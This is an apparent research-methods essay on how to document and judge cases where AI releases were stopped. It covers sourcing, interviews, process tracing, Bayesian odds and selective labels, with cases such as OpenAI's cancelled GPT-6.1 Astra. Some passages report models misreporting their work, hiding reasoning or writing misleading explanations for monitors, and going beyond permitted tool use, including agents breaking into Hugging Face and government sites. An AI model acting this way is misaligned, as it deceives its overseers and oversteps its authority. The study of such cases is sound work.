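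These accounts include names, dates, committee sizes and arguments, which is far more than most leaks provide. But every account of a veto came from someone whose job was to bring about such vetoes. The European Union was drafting its AI Act at the time, and the companies wanted rules flexible enough to keep up with new technology. Stories of committees turning down revenue would have helped them make that case. Campaigners told Reuters that such committees could not be truly independent. Nobody in the article described a committee hearing an objection and dismissing it, but that doesn't mean it never happened.

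### The Axios report of November 2026

A more recent investigation has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 24 November 2026, is based on more than two dozen unnamed sources. They said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. They also said that in internal tests some models had become difficult or impossible to control, and the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. According to the sources, people were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and whether to train new ones at all.

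This is good evidence that people at both companies had serious objections in late 2026. Two dozen sources are a lot for a story of this kind, and neither company disputed in its reply that the debates had taken place. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and added that a model is not safe just because it stays inside the company.

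The Axios article is not evidence that either company decided to withhold anything. It names no model that a company had planned to release on a certain date and then stopped. Exame, which covered the story the same day, pointed out that Axios had reported debates and that neither company had announced a general halt. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra a week earlier and began offering another new model in ChatGPT the day before the article appeared. A coder should record the article as an objection with an unknown outcome and leave it out of any count of averted deployments.

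The number of sources is also less informative than it looks. Some worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many people supported each claim or how many took part in the discussions rather than hearing about them. Even if all the sources were employees, they would be a small fraction of the staff, and alarmed people have more reason to contact a journalist than others do. "Many employees" could mean a majority of the safety researchers or a few dozen people in total.

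The article may be most valuable to researchers later. If one of the companies quietly drops a model in 2027, the article will show that some employees had raised the concern beforehand, so nobody will be able to say they made it up afterwards. The article also includes an easily missed lead from Anthropic's spokesperson, who mentioned delays to the training of a recent model to allow for more security. Six days later Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks, which is probably the same one. Company replies near the end of a long article deserve as much attention as the anonymous quotes at the top.

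### Whom to interview, and who will agree

For the hospital triage tool, the obvious interviewees are the nurse who objected and the manager who held the product back. They know the most, but they also have the most at stake in how the story is told. The researcher should also interview the person who changed the project schedule, the engineers who made the repair and the sales staff who told hospitals about the new date. These people may know little about the argument, but they can often confirm when the plan changed and what they heard at the time.

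Former employees are usually easier to interview than current ones, even with the confidentiality and exit agreements described earlier. This can skew the sample toward people whose objections were overruled, if they leave more often. Suppose companies heeded objections from 100 people and overruled objections from another 100. Ten of the first group have since left, and 40 of the second. If 30% of former employees and 10% of current ones agree to talk, the researcher will interview 12 people from the first group and 18 from the second. Heeded objections then make up 40% of the interviews, instead of half. A researcher can reduce this problem by setting separate targets for current and former staff, and by reporting how many people in each group refused.

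Confidentiality also removes the details needed to check an account. An executive named Spinelli told Fortune (2021) that he had cancelled AI projects over concerns about the technology, some at the software company LivePerson and some at earlier employers he declined to name. The projects used customers' data to predict their behaviour. He had worked at Amazon, the advertising firm McCann Worldgroup and Thomson Reuters, so there are few candidates for the unnamed employers, but his account includes no project names or dates. Researchers can follow it up as a lead, but they would be guessing if they counted it as several cases.

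Outside assessors may soon know things that employees cannot tell a researcher. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations that will examine its models from inside the company. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the terms for one of them, Apollo Research. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months and will publish two reports. It cannot publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a finding, Apollo can report the refusal, and researchers who read that will know there is something to ask about.

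People who agree to an interview usually want something from it. An executive may want credit for a careful decision, and someone who left after an argument may want to win it. Sources can also have a reason to stay silent, which makes them more believable if they talk. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, five days before the Axios article, and employees who owned shares could lose money if people thought its best models were unsafe to sell. Some sources may also have wanted politicians to step in, and members of Congress were calling for action within hours of the article. Neither motive shows whether a source was right, but a researcher should record the likely motives beside each claim.

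### How well people remember

Memories of a decision can be wrong even if the person has no motive to mislead. In *The Past Is the Past—or Is It?* (1992), Brian Golden asked hospital chief executives to recall the strategy their organisation had followed two years earlier, and compared their answers with accounts from that time, which he had checked against other evidence. The recollections did not match in 58% of cases.

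That figure is alarming for anyone who relies on interviews, but other researchers disputed how far it applies. Miller, Cardinal and Glick (1997) argued that it was partly due to how strategy was measured, and that recollections can be reasonably accurate when researchers ask better questions. They recommended letting people say that they do not remember, since people who have to answer will often guess. Strategy is also hard to recall precisely, and a manager probably remembers more reliably whether a launch moved from March to July. Recalling why it moved is closer to what Golden tested, because it requires judging what the organisation was trying to do.

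Hindsight bias makes the problem worse. This is the tendency to believe, once we know how something turned out, that we expected it all along. Before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, Fischhoff and Beyth (1975) asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes. When the students were later asked to remember their estimates, they tended to recall giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

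The bias can distort memories of an averted deployment in either direction. Suppose a rival company releases a similar triage tool and patients die. The nurse may then remember being certain of the danger, when she had only thought it worth checking. If the rival's tool works well, the manager may remember the delay as a technical matter and forget that the nurse's warning worried him. A researcher should find out what has happened to similar products since the decision, and be more cautious about recollections that fit the outcome neatly.

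A good interviewer asks first about dates and events, such as who was at the meeting and what the plan was the day before, and then about reasons. Asking how the person knows each thing also helps, because people often describe meetings they did not attend. The interviewer should show the person documents only after hearing an unaided account, and then note what changes.

### What interview studies have found

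Researchers have interviewed many people whose job is to make AI systems safer or fairer, though none of the studies below set out to find averted deployments. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 practitioners from 19 organisations. Most of the organisations acted on ethical problems only under pressure, for example from bad press. An employee's objection there probably has a better chance of succeeding if a similar product has just embarrassed a competitor.

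Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people in similar jobs at technology companies for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*. The interviewees struggled to get attention for ethics when everyone else was working towards a launch, and to show results because the companies rewarded what they could measure. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships they relied on. With little formal authority, they had to persuade product teams one at a time, often at some risk to their careers. An objection that succeeds this way may look to everyone else like a product team changing its mind, and reorganisations scatter the people who would remember the objection.

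In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) studied software engineers more generally, surveying 115 people and interviewing 21. The engineers' ethical concerns ranged from simple bugs to whether their whole industry should exist. Many could not resolve their concerns, because these conflicted with the company's incentives or because they could not afford to lose their jobs. Widder and colleagues concluded that engineers need more power, especially collectively, not just more help recognising ethical problems.

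Public bodies face different pressures. Chappidi and Singh cite a study by Kawakami and colleagues, which found that pressure from outside organisations was an important influence on American government agencies' decisions about whether to create or adopt AI tools. When an official remembers an internal objection, the worry may have begun with a campaign group or a vendor's competitor.

These studies suggest that objections work better with outside pressure or a powerful ally behind them, which is useful when choosing whom to interview. They can't show how often objections work. Three of them recruited people because of their jobs or concerns. Someone who objected once, succeeded quickly and went back to ordinary engineering would have had little reason to take part.

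### Counting sources instead of articles

The Axios report's main claims soon appeared in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* and Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*. With Exame and Axios itself, that makes five articles in at least three countries, but they all rest on Mills's interviews, so a researcher should count them as one source for the claims about the models.

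All four of the later articles credit Axios. When outlets don't credit a source, shared wording can reveal it. Daily Sabah and Yeni Şafak, both Turkish newspapers, describe reinforcement learning as "a training method in which models earn rewards for passing tests", a phrase Axios does not use. They also present the same facts in nearly the same order, so they probably share a second source, such as a news agency's summary of the Axios article. Shared mistakes are even better evidence, since two reporters are unlikely to make the same error independently.

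An IBTimes UK article mentions the attack on Hugging Face but says that "the supplied material" gives no date or model names, although both were easy to find by then. The writer evidently worked from a packet of text and did no reporting on that point.

A republished article with a new headline can look like a separate investigation. Euronews ran the 2021 story about ethics committees under a title about voice mimicry and mind control, on the same day that Insurance Journal ran it as *How Big Tech Ethics Panels Are Putting Brakes on AI* (2021). The opening paragraphs differ only in details such as British and American spelling. Searching for a distinctive sentence in quotation marks will usually find such copies in a minute.

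Several sources may also be repeating what one person told them. In a deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever testified about a long memo he had written for OpenAI's board criticising Altman. Most of its evidence came from a colleague, Mira Murati, and he had not checked some of it with the others involved. A reporter who spoke to Sutskever, Murati and a board member who had read the memo might have counted them as three independent sources.

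The following rules deal with most of these problems:

1. Trace each claim to the person who saw the event or the document that describes it, and count those. If the trail ends at "sources said", record the article as one source of unknown quality.
2. Corroborate the planned release, the objection and the stop separately. A company that confirms it delayed a product has not confirmed that anyone objected.
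3. Try to pair a document from the time with a person who was there. The document protects against bad memory, and the person can explain what the document leaves out.
4. Ask each interviewee whom they have discussed the matter with and what they have read about it. Two people who attended the same meeting are separate witnesses, but less so if they have spent years retelling the story to each other.
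5. Treat a company's "no comment" as missing data. A specific denial is evidence, and so is a specific confirmation, but both come from an interested party.

A case that fails some of these tests can stay in the data, as long as the coder marks which parts have only one source. Dropping every such case would leave mainly cases from famous companies, because several reporters are more likely to pursue the same story about them.

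### Logging searches that find nothing

A researcher may search for averted deployments at a hundred companies and find them at six. Without a log of the searches covering the other 94, nobody can tell whether those companies had no such cases, hid them well or were never properly searched. For every search, the log should give the date, source, exact search words, languages, period covered and number of results someone actually read. It should also separate different kinds of failure. For example, a government department's reply that it holds no information should be recorded separately from a refusal to answer, because only the first is evidence about what the department holds.

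The more likely a search was to find a case, the stronger the evidence against one when it finds nothing. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an organisation had an averted deployment, and that a news search would find such a case 30% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls only to 0.14 / 0.94, or about 15%. The 0.14 is the chance that there was a case and the search missed it (0.2 × 0.7), and the 0.94 adds the 80% chance that there was no case. This result is hardly worth reporting as a negative. If the organisation is a public body and a freedom-of-information request would find a case 90% of the time, an empty answer lowers the chance from 20% to 0.02 / 0.82, or about 2%, which is strong evidence that there was no case.

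Nobody knows these detection rates exactly, but researchers can test their procedure on known cases. They can give the organisations' names to a colleague who does not know the cases, and count how many cases the colleague finds by following the written instructions. If the colleague finds four out of six, the true rate for unknown cases is almost certainly lower than two-thirds, because somebody has already managed to find the known ones.

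Researchers should also repeat their searches. Amazon's recruiting tool took at least 21 months to become public, so a search that would have found nothing about it in the summer of 2018 would have found it immediately that November. Rerunning the same search terms each year lets researchers distinguish cases that have newly become public from those the first search missed.

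## How to test whether an internal objection caused the stop

The last row of the coding table for adult mode covered whether the objection caused the stop, and both entries were "unknown". To fill it in, a researcher has to ask whether the release would have gone ahead at that time and in that form if nobody had objected.

If the engineers building the hospital triage tool were so far behind that it would have missed March anyway, the nurse's objection didn't delay the tool, though it may have changed what the tool did when it came out. The researcher should also imagine the case with the flaw still in place but without any internal objections, including later ones. Suppose an engineer was about to raise the same problem a week after the nurse. The company would then have held the tool back even without the nurse's objection, so removing only hers would wrongly suggest that objections made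 no difference.

The researcher can't rerun the February meeting, so they have to work out what evidence each explanation would have left and then look for it. This method is called process tracing.

### Four tests of the evidence

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera described four tests for this kind of evidence in 1997, and Andrew Bennett built on them. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) sorts the tests by whether an explanation must pass to survive and whether passing is enough to confirm it.

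Straw-in-the-wind evidence makes an explanation slightly more or less believable. If the manager moved the launch two days after the nurse spoke, the timing suggests her objection was the reason, but an engineering problem could have come up in the same week.

A hoop test is a condition that an explanation must meet to remain possible. Suppose the explanation is that a manager postponed a launch because a nurse objected. The company must have had a launch to postpone, and the nurse must have spoken before the manager postponed it. If emails show that the manager changed the date in January, the nurse's warning in February cannot be the reason. Passing the test proves much less than failing it, because a manager may ignore an objection and later postpone the launch for another reason.

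Smoking-gun evidence strongly confirms an explanation, but the explanation can still hold without it. Meeting minutes would be such evidence if they showed that the manager approved the launch, heard the nurse's objection and withdrew the approval because of it. Few companies write this down, so a researcher who finds no such minutes has learned little about whether the objection caused the stop.

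A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and rules out the others. For example, a complete file on the decision might show that the nurse's warning was the only obstacle to a March launch.

The table assigns invented numbers to the four tests. The likelihood ratio is the chance of finding the evidence if the objection caused the stop, divided by the chance of finding it if the objection did not. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds that the objection was the cause.

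| Test | Evidence | Chance if the objection caused the stop | Chance if it did not | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | The plan changed soon after the objection | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | A planned launch, and an objection dated before the stop | 95% | 40% | 2.4 | 0.08 |
| Smoking gun | Minutes that give the objection as the reason | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |
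| Doubly decisive | A complete file with no other obstacle in it | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

The ratio for missing evidence uses 100% minus each percentage, so for the hoop test it is 5% divided by 60%. The ratio stays above zero because a document can be misdated or lost.

Collier warns against applying the four categories rigidly, since a clue's strength depends on what the researcher already knows. Suppose that when an objection causes a stop, the plan changes within a week of the objection 80% of the time. If the company changes its launch dates in one week out of twenty, a change would come that soon by chance only 5% of the time, so the timing is 16 times as likely if the objection caused the stop as if it didn't. If the company changes them every other week, the timing is only 1.6 times as likely. AI companies may be closer to the second case, since OpenAI delayed its open-weight model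 twice in about a month.

Doubly decisive tests are rare, but several weaker tests together can achieve the same result by eliminating the alternatives. Collier's example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", about the death of a racehorse trainer. Hoop tests rule out a suspicious visitor and suicide, which leaves the horse, although the direct evidence against the horse is mostly straws in the wind. This method depends on a complete list of possible causes, but a company can stop a release for a reason no outsider has thought of, such as a shortage of computers to run the model.

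### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

The main account of this case is the Wall Street Journal's report of 28 September 2026, which Mint republished. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra within days or weeks, aiming for October. The model was better than earlier ones at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without human help. Researchers raised safety concerns during internal testing, and OpenAI scrapped the release.

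Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told the Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two areas. It was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe, a problem OpenAI calls "scope authorization". Jain said the model had improved by showing less "laziness" when a task became difficult, but described a trade-off between this improvement and the second failure. The two may be connected because a model that keeps trying has more chances to overstep.

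According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, OpenAI intended to keep the base model for later versions of GPT-6, look for the root cause of the deception, and train the model with rewards for correct behaviour.

The case passes one hoop test because OpenAI had planned a release, though the exact date is not public. It probably passes the other, since the researchers raised concerns during testing and a company would normally make its final decision after that. But the public reports don't give the date of either the concerns or the decision, or the number of researchers who were worried. Jain's published remarks describe the model's failures and don't mention any objections. The claim that researchers raised concerns comes from the Journal, which does not give its source.

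Other coverage adds little on this point. CBS News, The Siasat Daily and LBC's *OpenAI scraps rollout of latest model amid safety concerns* all credit the Journal and quote the same statement from Jain.

### Other reasons OpenAI might have had

OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face that summer and gained access to Australian government and United Nations websites. The company had also just paused training its most capable models, so it may have wanted to avoid launching a new flagship. But it told the Journal that GPT-6.1 Astra was not one of the paused models and was a separate case.

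OpenAI also kept releasing other models. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna had come out the week before, and on the day of the cancellation a spokesperson said more would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Terra followed in October, despite its Critical rating for cybersecurity. General caution should have affected all of these models to some degree, even though a flagship attracts more attention, so it poorly explains a decision to stop only one.

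Politics is harder to rule out. OpenAI announced the cancellation on a Monday, the day before its president, Greg Brockman, was expected at a White House meeting with Donald Trump. A Senate subcommittee was holding a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. Florida's attorney general, who had been suing OpenAI since June, was also asking a court to stop it from going ahead with new models without outside oversight. Cancelling a model would have shown them all that OpenAI could restrain itself.

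It is less clear that this would have impressed Trump. CBS News reported that he had called worries that AI could endanger humanity a "hoax". The timing was also bad for business. The cancellation came the day before OpenAI's developer conference, where the company had launched products before, and on the same day that Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. The most useful missing fact is the date of the decision. If OpenAI decided before it knew about the White House meeting, the meeting cannot have caused the stop, although it could have influenced when OpenAI announced the decision.

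OpenAI may also have had little to gain from selling GPT-6.1 Astra. Its cheaper Sol line was improving quickly, and GPT-6.1 Sol cost $2 per million tokens (units of text) of input and $10 per million of output, a fifth of the price of GPT-6 Astra, going by the figures in Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). If Sol could do nearly everything GPT-6.1 Astra could, few customers would have paid more for Astra.

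OpenAI's figures for the next generation make this plausible. GPT-6.2 Sol came within half a percentage point of GPT-6.2 Astra on a coding benchmark at about a fifth of the cost per task, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). But OpenAI launched the two models together seven weeks later, so having a cheaper model nearly as good did not stop it from selling an expensive one.

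| Explanation | Evidence that would help most | Is it public? |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers objected and managers listened | Dated messages from the researchers, and the managers' replies | No; only the Journal's statement that researchers raised concerns |
| The model failed a preset test | The threshold, the date OpenAI set it, and the model's score | No; only the kinds of test OpenAI used for the previous model |
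| OpenAI was reacting to security incidents | Instructions to hold back other models as well | No; the other releases count against it |
| OpenAI was reacting to political attention | The date of the decision, and messages from staff who deal with government | Only the dates of the announcement and the political events |
| A cheaper model was good enough | Test scores and running costs for both models, and sales forecasts | Prices, but no direct comparison with GPT-6.1 Astra |

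### When a preset test does the work

OpenAI already had tests for both of the failures Jain named. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, from 3 September 2026, has sections on obeying restrictions and on avoiding deceptive interactions with users. The model's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a new test, based on the Hugging Face break-in, that checks whether a model facing a hard or impossible task exceeds its permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. If OpenAI gave GPT-6.1 Astra the same test, any overstepping would have counted as a decline from GPT-6 Astra's result.

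OpenAI also wrote that it had strengthened its alignment thresholds after the break-in. GPT-6.1 Astra may therefore have failed a written requirement, which would have ended the launch without anyone having to object. If so, the security incidents were an earlier cause of the stop, because they led OpenAI to write the requirement.

If missing a test threshold would have stopped the release even if the researchers had said nothing, their objection was not necessary. Since a failed test can count as an objection made in advance, whoever is studying the case should then ask whether the release would have gone ahead without the threshold. If it would have, the case is still an averted deployment, but a rule triggered the stop.

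The next release gives some reason to doubt that a simple rule caused the stop. According to the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, both new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. OpenAI released them anyway and said it was investigating, according to Infobae. So in November, at least, OpenAI did not treat every decline in honest reporting as a reason to stop a release. Honest reporting may have declined much further in GPT-6.1 Astra, or that model's problems with scope may have mattered more. Somebody may also have had to weigh the results, which would fit Jain's remarks about a trade-off.

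OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) also has a section called "Blocker Deception", which the September card's contents do not list. OpenAI may have added this test because staff noticed something in GPT-6.1 Astra that the older tests had missed. That would suggest that people, and not just preset tests, found the problem, but a section title is weak evidence. A system card for GPT-6.1 Astra itself would be far more useful. The recent updates on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include an addendum for GPT-6.1 Terra, but none for GPT-6.1 Astra.

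The public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI stopped the model because of how it behaved in testing. There is much weaker evidence that OpenAI would not have stopped it without the researchers' objections, and the evidence does not show whether stopping was right.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Bayesian updating combines uncertain evidence. It starts with the odds that a claim is true, called the prior odds, and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each piece of evidence. The claim here is that OpenAI would have released GPT-6.1 Astra in October if the researchers had not objected.

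Suppose the prior odds are 1 to 1. We might think Jain's detailed account of the two failures is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, which gives a ratio of 2. We might give the Journal's statement that researchers raised concerns a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying gives 1 × 2 × 1.5 = 3, so the odds are 3 to 1, a probability of 75%.

This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent, meaning that, whether or not the claim is true, knowing about one piece does not change the chance of finding the other. If the Journal learned of the researchers' concerns from Jain, both pieces come from the same spokesperson, and their original ratios can't be multiplied. The second ratio must be re-estimated given that Jain had already offered the first explanation. If Jain would have mentioned the researchers whether or not the claim was true, the new ratio is 1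 and the odds stay at 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

The table shows how much the result depends on the researcher's judgement. Each percentage is the probability that the objection was necessary.

| Combined ratio of the evidence | Prior 25% | Prior 50% | Prior 75% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.32 (weak evidence: 1.2 × 1.1) | 31% | 57% | 80% |
| 2 (both pieces from one spokesperson) | 40% | 67% | 86% |
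| 3 (2 × 1.5) | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| 12 (strong evidence: 4 × 3) | 80% | 92% | 97% |

A researcher could defend a prior of 25% by citing Chappidi and Singh's survey, in which ethical concerns played a part in 3 of 12 abandoned projects, though an ethical concern is not necessarily an objection that decided the outcome. Another researcher who thinks companies building frontier models are unusually alert to danger might start much higher. The two could read the same news report and still disagree by 40 percentage points or more.

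### When several causes combine

The calculation above compares the objection with everything else, but a stop can have more than one cause. Suppose OpenAI's managers would normally have overruled the researchers, and gave in only because the company was already under scrutiny. The release would then have gone ahead if either the objection or the scrutiny had been absent, so a coder should enter "yes" for both. Giving the objection 60% of the credit and the scrutiny 40% would make no sense, because neither would have stopped the release alone.

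The opposite problem arises if either cause would have been enough to stop the release. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed a binding test and the researchers who objected had also persuaded the managers, removing one cause at a time would suggest that neither mattered. Whoever studies the case has to imagine removing both together, and should record that each was sufficient but not necessary.

Parts of a decision can also have different causes. The researchers' concerns may have stopped the October launch, while OpenAI may have moved on to GPT-6.2 instead of repairing the older version for commercial reasons. Coding these as two decisions, as with adult mode, allows a separate cause to be recorded for each.

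In a 2019 addendum to his article, Collier credits Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations do not always exclude each other. Bayesian arithmetic only works with explanations that exclude each other, but a combination can be listed as a separate explanation. Suppose four explanations start at 25% each: the objection alone, a preset test alone, outside scrutiny alone, and the objection and scrutiny together. We then learn that OpenAI kept releasing other models. We might give this a 10% chance if scrutiny alone caused the stop, since scrutiny would probably have held back other models too, and a 60% chance under each of the other explanations.

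Multiplying gives 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.025 for scrutiny alone and 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 for each of the others, for a total of 0.475. Dividing by that total gives a probability of about 5% for scrutiny alone and about 32% for each of the others. The objection was necessary if it acted alone or together with scrutiny, so the chance that it was necessary rises from 50% to 63%. But the evidence does not help distinguish the objection from the preset test, because it is equally likely under both.

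### Whether the numbers are too precise

These probabilities are guesses, but a reader who sees only "75%" could easily take it for a statistic. Nobody has observed how often a head of safety systems gives a detailed explanation when the objection did not matter, so the ratio of 2 is not based on data. A researcher who wants a particular answer can also adjust the ratios to get it.

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, treat a probability as a rational degree of belief based on limited information, so it does not have to be a measured frequency. In an appendix, they reworked Fairfield's earlier study of taxes on economic elites, replacing its process-tracing tests with explicit Bayesian analysis. Bennett (2022), in *A Seminal Achievement*, reports a remark by the political scientist Macartan Humphreys that such analysis makes visible the judgements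 researchers had to make anyway. A researcher who writes that the objection "probably" caused the stop has also decided how much to trust Jain, without showing readers that decision.

This reply is a convincing reason to show the working, but not to publish a single figure. Researchers can reduce the temptation to adjust the ratios by having two people choose them separately, ideally before either has seen all the evidence, and by reporting the range of results. For GPT-6.1 Astra, that range might be 40% to 75%. If the ratios are listed beside the range, another researcher can see which one to change when OpenAI's test results or the date of its decision become public.

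## How to judge whether a stop prevented harm

Even if OpenAI published every email about GPT-6.1 Astra, the emails wouldn't show what the model would have done to its users. The hospital triage tool has the same problem. Holding it back in March may have saved lives if the nurse was right about chest pain, but it kept a useful tool from patients if she was wrong. The hospitals don't have the tool in either case, so they have no accidents from it to report.

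### Selective labels

Researchers have studied this difficulty most closely in American bail hearings. A judge has to predict whether a defendant would commit a crime or miss the court date if released. Researchers can check the prediction only for defendants the judge released, because someone in jail has little chance to do either. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju and colleagues call such data selectively labelled. The label is the outcome, and the judge's decision determines which defendants have one.

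Researchers can't assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones, since judges jail the people they consider risky. Comparing defendants with identical files doesn't solve this, because a judge may react to courtroom behaviour that nobody recorded, so two such defendants can still pose different risks.

One way around the problem is to compare judges who are assigned cases at random. Suppose two judges get 100 defendants each. The lenient judge releases 90, of whom 18 reoffend. The strict judge releases 70, of whom 10 reoffend. Because random assignment made the groups alike, jailing 20 more people prevented about 8 from reoffending. If the strict judge jails everyone the lenient one would, the other 12 would not have reoffended if released.

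Lakkaraju and colleagues use such differences to test computer predictions with a method they call contraction. It starts with the 90 people the lenient judge released and removes those the program rates as riskiest until 70 are left. If fewer than 10 of these 70 reoffended, the program chose better than the strict judge.

### Why AI releases are harder to compare

American judges make millions of bail decisions a year, according to *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018). A company might decide on only a few major AI releases a year, and these could be as different as a chatbot, a video generator and a coding tool. Nobody randomly assigns the same product to a cautious company and a reckless one.

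With so few cases, it is often possible to estimate only a range. Suppose a company considers ten releases and stops two, and two of the other eight cause harm. Then between two and four of the ten caused harm or would have, depending on the two it stopped. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out assumptions that allow an exact estimate. Among cases that look alike on paper, the decision must be unrelated to the outcome, and every kind of case must have had a real chance of being stopped and of going ahead. The nurse may have known something that was not in the test results, which would violate the first assumption. AI releases usually violate both. A company may violate the second, for example, by releasing every spelling checker and no voice-copying tool, which leaves no released and stopped products of the same kind to compare.

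Better records would help, but *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) argues that standard corrections for missing labels often fail even when the data include everything the decision-maker saw. The paper suggests filling in some of those labels where experts consistently agree. A researcher could try this by giving the triage tool's test results to five doctors who don't know what the company decided. If all five would have stopped the tool, there is more reason to trust the nurse's warning, although all five could be making the same mistake.

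Court cases and AI deployments differ in two other ways. A court learns fairly soon whether a defendant came back, whereas discrimination by a hiring tool can go unnoticed for years. A company can also fix a product before releasing it, so the version whose outcome can be observed may not be the one that someone objected to.

A researcher therefore has to look for a substitute for the missing outcome. It could come from a rival's similar product, a later release by the same company, or a limited trial.

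### What a rival's release can show

Face search identifies a stranger from a photograph. According to Fast Company Middle East, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in 2011 that it was the one technology Google had built and then judged too dangerous to release. Facebook also built a similar tool and held it back. The start-up Clearview AI later collected billions of photos from the web without asking anyone and offered a face search to hotels, billionaires and the police.

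Kashmir Hill, the New York Times reporter who publicly revealed Clearview in January 2020, discussed what followed in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Your Face Belongs to Us*. Individual police officers could get a free trial by entering an email address, and they used the app in real cases before anyone had independently tested its accuracy. Clearview submitted its software to the American standards institute, NIST, only years later. Privacy regulators in Europe, Canada and Australia found that Clearview had broken the law. By September 2023 it had left Europe but had not paid its fines, and its database had grown to about 30 billion images. In the United States it settled a lawsuit by agreeing not to sell database access to private companies or individuals.

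Hill has also written about people whom police wrongly arrested after a face match. She told WHYY in *Face Recognition and What it Means for Our Privacy* that officers handcuffed one man in front of his two young daughters, and he spent a night in jail. Other companies also sell face recognition to the police, so a researcher can't count every such arrest against Clearview. Clearview's record also includes uses that many people welcome. Harvard Gazette's *how facial recognition app poses threat to privacy civil liberties* (2023) mentions the attack on the US Capitol, and Russian soldiers killed in Ukraine, whose bodies could go back to their families once identified.

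This history shows that the fear had some basis. The technology worked well enough for people to use it on strangers, and its first seller took few precautions. The history is much weaker evidence of the harm Google or Facebook would have caused. They might have tested the tool properly and let people opt out, in which case Clearview's record overstates the danger. But they could also have given it to hundreds of millions of people, including stalkers, while Clearview ended up selling mainly to the police. A tool released in 2011 would probably also have made more mistakes, since the technology improved greatly in the following years.

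We also need to know whether Clearview would have existed if Google had released face search first. Suppose Google's face search would have caused 100 wrongful identifications a year and Clearview's causes 40. If Clearview would have started anyway, Google's decision not to release prevents 100 a year. If Clearview found customers only because Google stayed out, it prevents 60. Hill thinks somebody else would probably have done the same if Clearview had not, but she also says its founders were unusual in being willing to break a taboo, so her evidence is consistent with either figure.

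A rival can also influence the company that stopped. In Hill's view, Facebook "could afford to bide its time until some other company broke through" (quoted in SiliconANGLE's 2023 review of her book). If so, Facebook was partly waiting to see how the public would react to another company. No launch date or named objector is known at either company, so both cases should be recorded as possible averted deployments.

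### What a later release can show: GPT-2

A later release by the same company avoids some of these problems, because the product and its maker are more or less the same. OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019: 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reported what OpenAI and its research partners had learned by then.

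| What they examined | What they found | What remained unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Public forums where people organise disinformation or abuse | Some talk of misuse, which had declined by mid-May; a few explicit plans; no direct misuse | What governments and skilled criminal groups were doing in private |
| Whether readers believe invented news stories (Cornell University) | Hand-picked stories from the 355-million version seemed credible about 66% of the time; those from the two larger versions about 75%, close to real New York Times articles | Whether propagandists would find the model worth using |
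| Retraining on extremist texts (Middlebury Institute) | The model quickly picked up an ideology and wrote fairly consistent texts | Whether extremists would go to the trouble |
| Software that recognises GPT-2's writing | About 95% accuracy on the full model | How well it would work against someone trying to evade it |

The findings partly support OpenAI's original fear, because the model could write fake news that people believed and extremists could have adapted the model. But the people discussing misuse in public showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI concluded that the threat from less skilled users was not as immediate as it had thought. It also believed that press attention after the February announcement had prompted much of the discussion. The announcement, which critics called a publicity exercise, may have created some of the interest OpenAI later monitored.

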